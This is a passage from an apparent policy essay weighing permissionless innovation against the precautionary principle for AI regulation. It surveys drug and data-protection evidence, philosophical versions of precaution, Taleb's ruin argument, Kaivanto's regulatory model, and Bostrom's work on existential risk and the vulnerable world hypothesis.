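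Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged Peltzman's method in the same journal in 1975. Drug launches had already begun to fall before the law passed, which makes it hard to blame the law for the whole decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, and about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable effectiveness requirement at the time. They still thought that regulation had at least doubled the cost of a new American drug. The FDA's later review also suggests that Peltzman underestimated how many useless drugs were on sale. The law probably reduced the supply of new drugs considerably, but by less than he claimed.

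Peltzman could not observe the injuries that patients would have suffered from drugs that companies never sold. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children worldwide, shows how large such harms can be. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to clear the drug without better evidence. But she did so under the old law, before the effectiveness requirement that Peltzman studied, so the case is strong evidence for checking safety before sale and much weaker evidence for that requirement.

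For AI, it also matters who loses from a delay. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball argues that labs earn their money in the few months before competitors catch up with a new model, so every week of waiting hurts them. Everyone else loses less if customers can use another model that is nearly as good, and more if the delayed model would have done something no other could.

### Barriers to entry and rules that stay

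Compliance also costs a large company less, in proportion to its sales, than a small one. A firm with a thousand lawyers can afford a new approval process that would put a start-up out of business, and once it has paid for approval it has little reason to want the process abolished. Thierer adds that governments seldom revisit old rules. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 per cent had been updated only once.

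Recent evidence on market entry comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, the economists estimated that the GDPR reduces both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

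The economists argue that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so if half as many people try, some successes are lost along with the apps nobody would have used. That is plausible, but the estimate of consumers' losses depends heavily on it. The economists also acknowledge that they do not count the law's possible privacy benefits. For example, companies could not leak or sell data they no longer collected.

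Opponents of prior approval often cite the study, though the GDPR doesn't require anyone to get an app approved. It imposes general duties from the first day and punishes violations afterwards. The results show that the cost of complying with a broad law can deter small developers even when they don't need permission. Advocates of permissionless innovation can fairly use the results against heavy regulation in general, but they are as much evidence against detailed duties that agencies enforce after the fact as against licences.

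The app study was also not designed to show that large firms gained. A study of websites by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg comes closer to showing this. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors, and the market among the remaining suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated.

Regulators can reduce this effect by exempting small firms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for preemptive regulation of only the most advanced AI systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. A start-up that cannot afford to build such a system would not have to comply. Large firms can also entrench themselves without help from regulators, as carmakers did. The survey of old rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ban on lead in paint can go unrevised for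 fifty years without becoming obsolete. Expiry dates would address the complaint about persistence more directly than having no rule.

### When proponents accept control in advance

Readers of the first edition of Thierer's book kept asking him when precaution does make sense, so he added a section on it. He accepts government restrictions on uranium and bazookas. He says precaution might be right where a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not where it is improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. In a post for Technology Liberation Front (2020), he added that binding law will still be necessary for genuine existential threats, although he thinks people use the term far too loosely.

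How much he concedes depends on whether a harm must meet all of these conditions or only one. The book seems to require all of them, but the 2022 essay and Thierer's draft chapter *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI* join them with "or". If irreversible catastrophe is enough, then proposals to control the most powerful AI models in advance deserve consideration under his own rule. If the harm must also be highly probable and immediate, hardly any new technology will qualify until the damage is about to begin, and lawmaking is too slow to prevent it by then. He thinks autonomous weapons already pass the test and some police profiling software may, but these examples don't settle the question because people can already describe their dangers in detail.

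The condition about probability is also hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit analysis that Thierer recommends. Suppose one technology is certain to kill 50,000 people and another has a one per cent chance of killing ten million. The expected number of deaths is twice as high for the second, so cost-benefit analysis would give more weight to its harm, but Thierer's condition excludes that harm because it is not "highly probable".

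Thierer replies that if a small chance of an enormous disaster were always enough to block an invention, anyone could stop any invention by imagining a bad enough outcome. He also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that steps to avert a catastrophe can create catastrophic risks of their own. He thinks this warning is especially likely to matter for AI because, as the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues, the major powers won't give up AI capabilities while their adversaries pursue them.

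These are good reasons to demand evidence before restricting anything. But the company that built a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it, so someone who insists on evidence of harm has reason to support compulsory testing and disclosure, even while opposing a power to block release. Wildavsky went further in principle. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) says that in a situation so precarious that the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The remaining disagreement is about whether advanced AI creates such a situation.

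### The position on AI in 2025 and 2026

Most defenders of permissionless innovation now want governments to regulate what people do with AI and to leave its development alone. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has campaigned for this approach, which would also protect the AI companies it invests in. Stout (2026) offers a more precise version in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*. He accepts that highly capable systems may be dangerous in areas like hacking and biology, but he thinks the danger comes from particular capabilities and from who can use them. He suggests clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, and perhaps bank-style identity checks for access to the most sensitive capabilities. He also wants defensive AI to spread as widely as possible.

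Stout's proposal is narrower than general oversight, but it still requires some control in advance. A company can't restrict access to a dangerous capability until someone has found that capability by testing the model. Identity checks also do little once a developer has released a model for anyone to download.

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate the uses of AI within a country, and says that such regulation is already under way (Koonin, 2026). He is much more doubtful about regulating development at the global frontier, partly because compliance would be so hard to verify. This objection doesn't depend on AI being safe, and better verification would weaken it even for someone whose view of the risks hadn't changed.

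The events of 2026 gave the movement another argument, that officials may abuse a power to approve AI models. After the administration's clash with Anthropic, Thierer warned in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) about what could happen to "politically unfavored actors". In the libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free expression. The argument is convincing against a system with secret criteria, but less so against published standards that a company could enforce in court.

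Cato has been more favorable toward voluntary arrangements. In October 2026, the White House and several leading AI companies agreed on a set of frontier responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the agreement a positive step in many ways. It fits Thierer's 2017 prediction that soft law would become the normal way to govern new technologies.

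Thierer opposes control in advance as firmly as ever. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause AI development indefinitely, create a new federal department and set prison sentences of up to 20 years. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which Thierer wrote with Nicholas Thielman, opposes the bill and cites a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Spending on data centres is a cost, however, and counts in favour of AI only if what they produce turns out to be worth more. After the November elections, Thierer predicted in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that a growing patchwork of state laws would burden smaller companies most.

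Others have changed their position. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* describes growing nervousness on the right in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In June 2026, the Trump administration, which had opposed most restrictions on AI, issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported this as a sharp change of course.

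Ball accepts much of the case against regulation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" and said his main fear was that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement too early. Yet he co-wrote the Carnegie proposal for preemptive regulation. In his June 2026 essay, according to SmarterX, he proposed that government-certified auditors check each lab against its own published safety framework, so that officials would no longer have to clear individual models. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to work on frontier policy, a job that gives him a stake in the outcome (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

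Stout had criticised a similar scheme about seven weeks before Ball's essay. He argued that auditors paid by the companies they inspect may go easy on them, as credit-rating agencies did. To be effective, the auditors would also need licences, access to confidential systems and the power to revoke a certificate, so the state would still be supervising AI, but through intermediaries.

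## The precautionary principle and its logic

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave precaution one of its first philosophical defences in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought modern technology had become too powerful for people to rely on learning from their mistakes. He argued that people may gamble with their own property but have no right to risk the existence of humanity. He therefore recommended a "heuristic of fear", by which decision makers should give more weight to pessimistic forecasts about a technology when forecasts conflict.

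According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, John Harris and Søren Holm argued in 2002 that the precautionary principle leads to false beliefs, because people who keep discounting reassuring evidence will end up wrong about the world. The usual reply is that a regulator can act on an assumption without believing it. For example, toxicologists often set a limit for people by taking a dose that did animals no harm and dividing it by 100. They leave this margin because they don't know how sensitive people are, not because they think people are 100 times as sensitive as rats, and they can drop it when they find out.

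### Rio and Wingspread

The principle entered law through environmental policy. West Germany adopted it in the 1970s to deal with problems such as acid rain and North Sea pollution, and it then spread through international agreements. More than twenty definitions now exist, but most arguments are about two of them.

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" must not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures". They may still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or the danger is slight.

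The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), agreed on by scientists, lawyers and environmentalists in Wisconsin, is more demanding. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It does not require the harm to be serious and does not mention cost, although it asks decision makers to examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

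Some environmentalists have gone further. In testimony to the US Senate in 2002, Brent Blackwelder, the president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, called for preventing activities that carry a risk of significant damage "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur" (quoted in Kaivanto 2025, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*). Taken literally, this requires certainty, a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

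The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that all versions of the precautionary principle have the same three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If an activity might do a certain kind of damage, and the evidence for this reaches a certain level, people should take a certain measure.

| | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rio** | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
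| **Wingspread** | Any harm to human health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| **Blackwelder** | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | A halt until science shows that the damage will not occur |

These versions can be strict in one respect and lenient in another, although writers usually rank them on a single scale from weak to strong. Blackwelder's formula has a higher threshold of damage than Wingspread's but a much harsher remedy. A legislature could also act on very little evidence but choose a mild remedy, such as requiring developers to report accidents.

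The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence. It argues that this danger could in theory warrant precautionary regulation because scientists still disagree about it, whereas opponents of regulation use the same disagreement as a reason to ignore the danger. If the Rio Declaration's wording extends from the environment to technology, as the paper maintains, the opponents need a better argument than uncertainty. They may have one, since the declaration covers only cost-effective measures and leaves open whether a licence or a moratorium on AI would qualify.

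### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. He took it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulating and not regulating both create possible risks, so the principle rules out both.

In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat can react in the body to form chemicals known to cause cancer, so a strong precautionary principle would seem to require a ban. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, and nobody had found another preservative that did everything they do, so the same principle also forbids the ban. Hansen and Tickner describe how American officials reduced the cancer risk without banning nitrites. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture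 required bacon producers to use less nitrite and combine it with vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens.

Sunstein thought that weak versions escape the paradox only by being trivial, since nobody insists on absolute proof before acting. But officials have insisted on such proof in the past. For example, they ignored the dangers of asbestos partly because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease.

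Sunstein's objection to strong versions is better. The economist Alan Randall replied that it assumes both that any risk will trigger the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Most formulations do refer to severe dangers, but the Wingspread text does not, so the objection holds against it as written. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes, and his critics have mostly tried to work out where such a principle should apply.

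### Gardiner and the worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrowed the precautionary principle using maximin, a rule from decision theory. Under maximin, people compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is useful when probabilities are unknown because it doesn't require them, but ignoring known probabilities can lead to absurd choices.

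Suppose that a technology has a 99.9 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 10,000, while rejecting it changes nothing. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 99.9 − 10 = 89.9

Anyone who maximises expected value would accept the technology. Maximin forbids it, because losing 10,000 is worse than no change. It would forbid the technology even if the possible loss were 1. If the possible loss is 1,000,000, the expected value falls to about −900 and both rules forbid the technology. The rules give different answers whenever the possible loss is smaller than 99,900.

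Gardiner would not apply maximin to this example. Borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, he limited it to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

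The example fails the first condition because its probabilities are known. But suppose experts put the chance of losing 10,000 anywhere between 0.01 and 5 per cent. The technology's expected value is favourable only if that chance is below about 1 per cent, so the estimates no longer give a clear answer, and avoiding the worst case becomes more reasonable.

For AI, people are likely to argue most about the second condition. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases cares a great deal about what a ban would give up, and a dying patient may find the guaranteed minimum unacceptable. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition as requiring a loss so bad that no gain could make up for it. Most accidents don't meet that standard, though extinction may. Gardiner's version therefore leaves people arguing over whether his conditions hold, as he admits they already do about climate change.

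Greg Bognar, another philosopher, objected that Gardiner's rule is redundant. He argued that if people assign equal probabilities to outcomes they know nothing about and then maximise expected value, they will make the same decisions as they would under the rule in the cases Gardiner had in mind. But the probabilities then depend on how people list the outcomes. The chance of disaster is a half if the list is "success" and "disaster", but a third if it is "great success", "modest success" and "disaster", although nobody has learned anything new. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating unknown probabilities as if they were known, like the odds in a casino.

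Hansson also devised a case in which it is unclear what caution requires. A lake is dying, and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, but would always do some harm to animals that drink the water. The worst outcome is to add the chemical and still lose the lake, so maximin recommends doing nothing. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best alternative in every scenario and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. With Hansson's figures, it recommends treating the lake. Hansson considers the maximin answer the precautionary one, but many people who wanted to protect the lake would probably treat it.

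### Steel's consistency test

Daniel Steel, a philosopher who wrote a 2014 book on the principle, lets regulators adjust all three of Manson's parts but requires the parts to fit together. He starts from a rule close to Rio's, that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. He then requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. If several precautions pass this test, regulators should choose the cheapest. Steel uses the term "proportionality" for the combination of consistency and this preference for the cheapest precaution.

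A rule against anything that might kill people would forbid nitrites, which might cause cancer, but it would also forbid banning them, because the ban might cause deaths from botulism. Regulators could fix this by requiring stronger evidence of harm or choosing a different remedy. Reducing the nitrite and adding vitamin C avoids the contradiction, since it lowered the risk of cancer without bringing back botulism.

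This is the most direct answer to Sunstein, because it turns his paradox into a test that some versions of the precautionary principle pass. But it works only as well as regulators can foresee a remedy's side effects. When countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes that did much less damage to ozone, but some proved toxic to laboratory animals and many added to global warming.

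The test also applies to supporters of a moratorium on AI. If a delay in finding cures counts as a serious harm, a principle that covers any possible harm forbids both releasing a model and delaying it. Supporters must therefore show either that the evidence for the danger is better than the evidence for the lost cures, or that the danger is of a different kind.

### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that the principle should apply only to risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. For other risks, they recommend ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis.

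Taleb and colleagues agree with advocates of permissionless innovation that progress comes from tinkering and small failures, but they insist that no single failure should be able to destroy the whole system. Their principle therefore allows a cautious person to cross the road, despite the common complaint that it wouldn't. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake doesn't spread, and other pedestrians may learn from it.

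Their best-known argument is about repetition. If an activity carries a probability *p* of ruin each time, and the risks are independent, then the chance of ruin over *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an action carries a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin, taking it 1,000 times gives about a 63 per cent chance of ruin (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and taking it 5,000 times gives a chance of more than 99 per cent. Each attempt may look reasonable by itself, and a society that accepts one has no obvious reason to refuse the next.

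The arithmetic is correct, but Taleb and colleagues conclude from it that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That follows only if the risk keeps recurring and doesn't shrink fast enough. If the first attempt carries a 0.1 per cent risk and people learn enough from each attempt to halve the risk of the next, the total never exceeds 0.2 per cent. The conclusion also depends on whether the risks are independent. If a hundred companies release nearly identical AI models and the first does no harm, the rest are probably safer than they seemed. If each new model is much more capable than the last, the risk may grow instead. People can't tell from the formula which of these is happening.

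Taleb and colleagues also argue against risking ruin even once. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then makes the expected harm infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it.

This argument fails when every option carries some risk of ruin. Suppose that a technology creates a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction but would also remove a 1 per cent chance of extinction from a natural pandemic. Using it and banning it both have an infinite expected harm, so the argument can't identify the safer option, and Sunstein's paradox returns. Choosing whichever option makes ruin less likely would fix this, but it requires estimating the probabilities, which the infinite harm was supposed to make unnecessary. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they distrust intervention in general and would rather remove a source of danger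 than add something new to counter it. That preference is little help against a danger that nobody can remove.

Even finite losses might be impossible to trade against ordinary gains. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle contradicts basic conditions of rational choice. One of these conditions is, roughly, that a small enough change in the chance of a catastrophe can always balance a change in lesser outcomes. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* replies that this condition is doubtful if people can't compare the two kinds of outcome.

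The most useful point in the ruin argument is that doubt about a risk estimate can be a reason for more caution, although people who distrust a scientific model often take their doubt as a reason to relax. Suppose a model puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so that the true figure is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent. The average is then about 0.5 per cent, five times the original estimate. The doubt makes the technology look more dangerous, even if the harm it could cause is finite.

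Applying the principle requires deciding which technologies can cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues exclude small amounts of nuclear power because its accidents are local and well studied, but include genetically modified crops because the plants can spread. They base this distinction on a theory of how harm spreads, so they give very little weight to years of safe use. That is reasonable if the theory correctly identifies how ruin could happen, but if it doesn't, hardly any evidence could correct the mistake.

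### Late lessons and false alarms

Supporters of precaution also appeal to history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume appeared in 2001, covers fourteen hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The first reports of radiation injuries came in 1896, and the first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. The agency offers a plausible reason for slow responses to such warnings: the costs of prevention are immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the harm from doing nothing usually comes later and is harder to trace.

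Steel argues from these cases that if regulators keep making the same kind of serious mistake, they should look for something to correct it. He also examined alleged cases of excessive precaution. In many of them, governments had never regulated, and most of the rules they did introduce were limited and easy to reverse.

All the case studies in the first volume were missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms but received none they thought suitable. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), included Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms, only four of which met their definition.

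Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of works, including one by Wildavsky. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and turned to journal articles only if they found neither.

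The total depends heavily on what they left out. It excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator acted on it, although the claim led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. They classed the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer as unsettled, but a review that the World Health Organization commissioned found no link in 2024. Other unsettled cases may also turn out to be harmless.

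Even a few false alarms can be expensive. In 1976 the American government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The federal health department spent over $100 million on the programme, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, of a rare nerve disease that was more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, because several theories at the time predicted an epidemic and every earlier new strain had caused one.

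The most serious objection to these studies is that their cases are not a representative sample of warnings, so they cannot be used to estimate how often warnings are right. The agency studied famous hazards after the harm was known, and critics of regulation collected most of the 88 cases because they looked like overreactions. A search for "health scares" would also probably miss a useful drug that reached patients two years late. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings therefore goes beyond their evidence.

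A better study would list every warning scientists published in a given year, before anyone knew the outcome, and follow each one for decades. Existing studies do show that regulators have sometimes waited a very long time to act after a credible warning, and cited the lack of proof as a reason. This is good evidence for Rio's principle but much weaker evidence for Wingspread's, because a regulator who acted on every warning would also have acted on the wrong ones.

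### Can a regulator follow both principles?

EU officials are supposed to apply the precautionary principle and also to consider how their rules affect innovation. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, argues that this is coherent if both principles take their weak forms. A sensible regulator would count both what society loses if a safe technology is blocked, as the weak innovation principle requires, and what it loses if a harmful one is allowed, as the weak precautionary principle requires.

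Kaivanto models the decision with signal detection theory, a method for deciding whether noisy evidence indicates something real. The regulator has imperfect evidence about a technology and calculates a threshold:

*L* = (probability that it is safe ÷ probability that it is harmful) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed warning)

Each loss is how much worse the error is than the right decision. The regulator should restrict the technology if the evidence is at least *L* times as likely when the technology is harmful as when it is safe.

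Suppose a technology has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful and a missed warning would do 10 times as much damage as a false alarm. Then *L* is 99 ÷ 10, or about 10, and the regulator needs fairly strong evidence of harm to restrict it. If a missed warning would do 1,000 times as much damage, *L* falls to about 0.1. The regulator should then restrict the technology unless the evidence is more than ten times as likely to appear if the technology is safe as if it is harmful.

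If *L* is close enough to zero, no experiment scientists can currently run is likely to change the decision, so the regulator should restrict the technology immediately. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If *L* is extremely high, the regulator should immediately give a green light. Anything in between is an amber light, and the regulator should wait and monitor.

The idea of proceeding with caution helps to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under supervision, usually for a limited time and on a small scale. Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in 2024. The small scale limits the harm if a warning is missed, and the trial gives the regulator evidence it would otherwise lack.

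The two weak principles are compatible in this model, but mainly because they are now part of the same calculation. One official may think that a missed warning is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and another that it is 1,000 times as bad. They can accept both principles, look at the same evidence and still reach opposite decisions. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will dispute how bad each error is. The model also predicts that people will become polarised if they stop trusting science to tell safe technologies from harmful ones, because the evidence then has no effect and the decision depends entirely on what each group already believed and feared.

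The formula also requires a probability that a technology is harmful, but the weak precautionary principle matters most where scientists can't supply a reliable one. Steel reads the principle as a reason not to rely on cost-benefit analysis in such cases. Kaivanto thinks a regulator can represent scientific uncertainty as a wide spread of probabilities, which Rio's wording allows. But on Steel's reading, the regulator would have to decide without the probabilities the formula needs, so the model can't show that the two principles agree.

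The losses must also be finite. If ruin counts as an infinite loss, *L* is zero and the light is always red. The light is always green for someone who treats giving up innovation as an infinite loss. Kaivanto accepts that this makes the strong forms of the two principles contradict each other.

Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes can work for particular uses of AI but not for general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything people will do with such a model or estimate the harm that would result. Some of these models also run on users' computers and spread easily across borders, so a trial might not stay small. The argument for compatibility therefore works for an AI system that reads scans in a few hospitals, where officials can name and count the possible errors. It is much less useful for frontier models, whose possible harms are the main reason people apply the precautionary principle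 to AI.

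## The argument from existential risk

People who fear that advanced AI could end humanity usually accept that trial and error works for cars, medicines and most software. They want an exception for a few technologies, and their argument for it has four premises:

1. Some technologies could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover.
2. Trial and error cannot correct such a mistake.
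3. Control in advance can make the catastrophe less likely.
4. The costs of that control, including any new dangers it creates, are smaller than the harm it prevents.

If all four hold for a technology, governments should control it before anyone uses it. The argument resembles Taleb's case against risking ruin, but it doesn't depend on treating the harm as infinite, so people can still compare the danger of acting with the danger of waiting.

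### What makes a risk existential

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A recession, for example, can affect a whole country, but the country can recover. A people may not survive a genocide. Existential risks affect all of humanity, which could not recover.

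Bostrom's definition excludes some terrible events, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from them. But it includes anything that would stop humanity from ever developing further, even if nobody died early. His argument can therefore support a long delay or strict control of one technology, but not a permanent halt to all of them.

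### Safety and speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) applied this idea to the very distant future. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If people settled it and each star supported ten billion of them, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like an overwhelming argument for haste.

Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should nearly always choose safety over speed, because a delay loses a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years, or one per cent of that time. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

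This conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, people have obligations to those who are alive or will be, but no one is harmed if merely possible people never exist. Bostrom thought that someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, because people alive today will die of old age if better medicine arrives too late.

In a working paper 23 years later, he examined the person-affecting view more closely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years.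 If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to one in three. The calculation also assumes that the only choice is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows AI to become safer with time, waiting is often best in his models, usually for less than ten years. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, so even this argument for speed includes some control in advance.

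The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay differs greatly between the two moral views. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is three quarters of one per cent of humanity. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay benefits people now alive only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. For someone who counts every possible future life, a reduction of a ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough.

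In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration while ignoring its narrow assumptions. Bostrom replied that he would argue only that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, not that it is correct.

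### Whose values set the stakes

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the moral assumptions behind much of this work, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines three beliefs: that people should maximise total well-being, partly by bringing more happy people into existence; that humans should be free to develop into something beyond human; and that effects on the distant future matter most. Both worked at institutes that study existential risk when they wrote the first version (2021).

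Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a much broader group than utilitarians. They also point out a strange result of Bostrom's approach. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. They consider it undemocratic for a small group with unusual values, based mostly at a few elite universities and funded largely by the very rich, to decide which risks everyone else should take.

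This is a good objection to the definition, but it weakens the argument for control less. Killing eight billion people is wrong on nearly every moral view, and Cremer and Kemp agree that people with different values have reason to worry about extinction. Even if only people alive today count, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. If the distant future is left out, however, safety no longer outweighs almost every other concern, so supporters of control need reasonable estimates of the risk and of how much their policy would reduce it.

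### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care.

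Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept this secret for long. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world, and among billions of people, some would have wanted to destroy a city.

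The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
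- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology posed an existential risk.

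He describes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful states gain a reason to use destructive weapons. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines so that they could retaliate after an attack. If submarines had been easy to find, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other would do so first.
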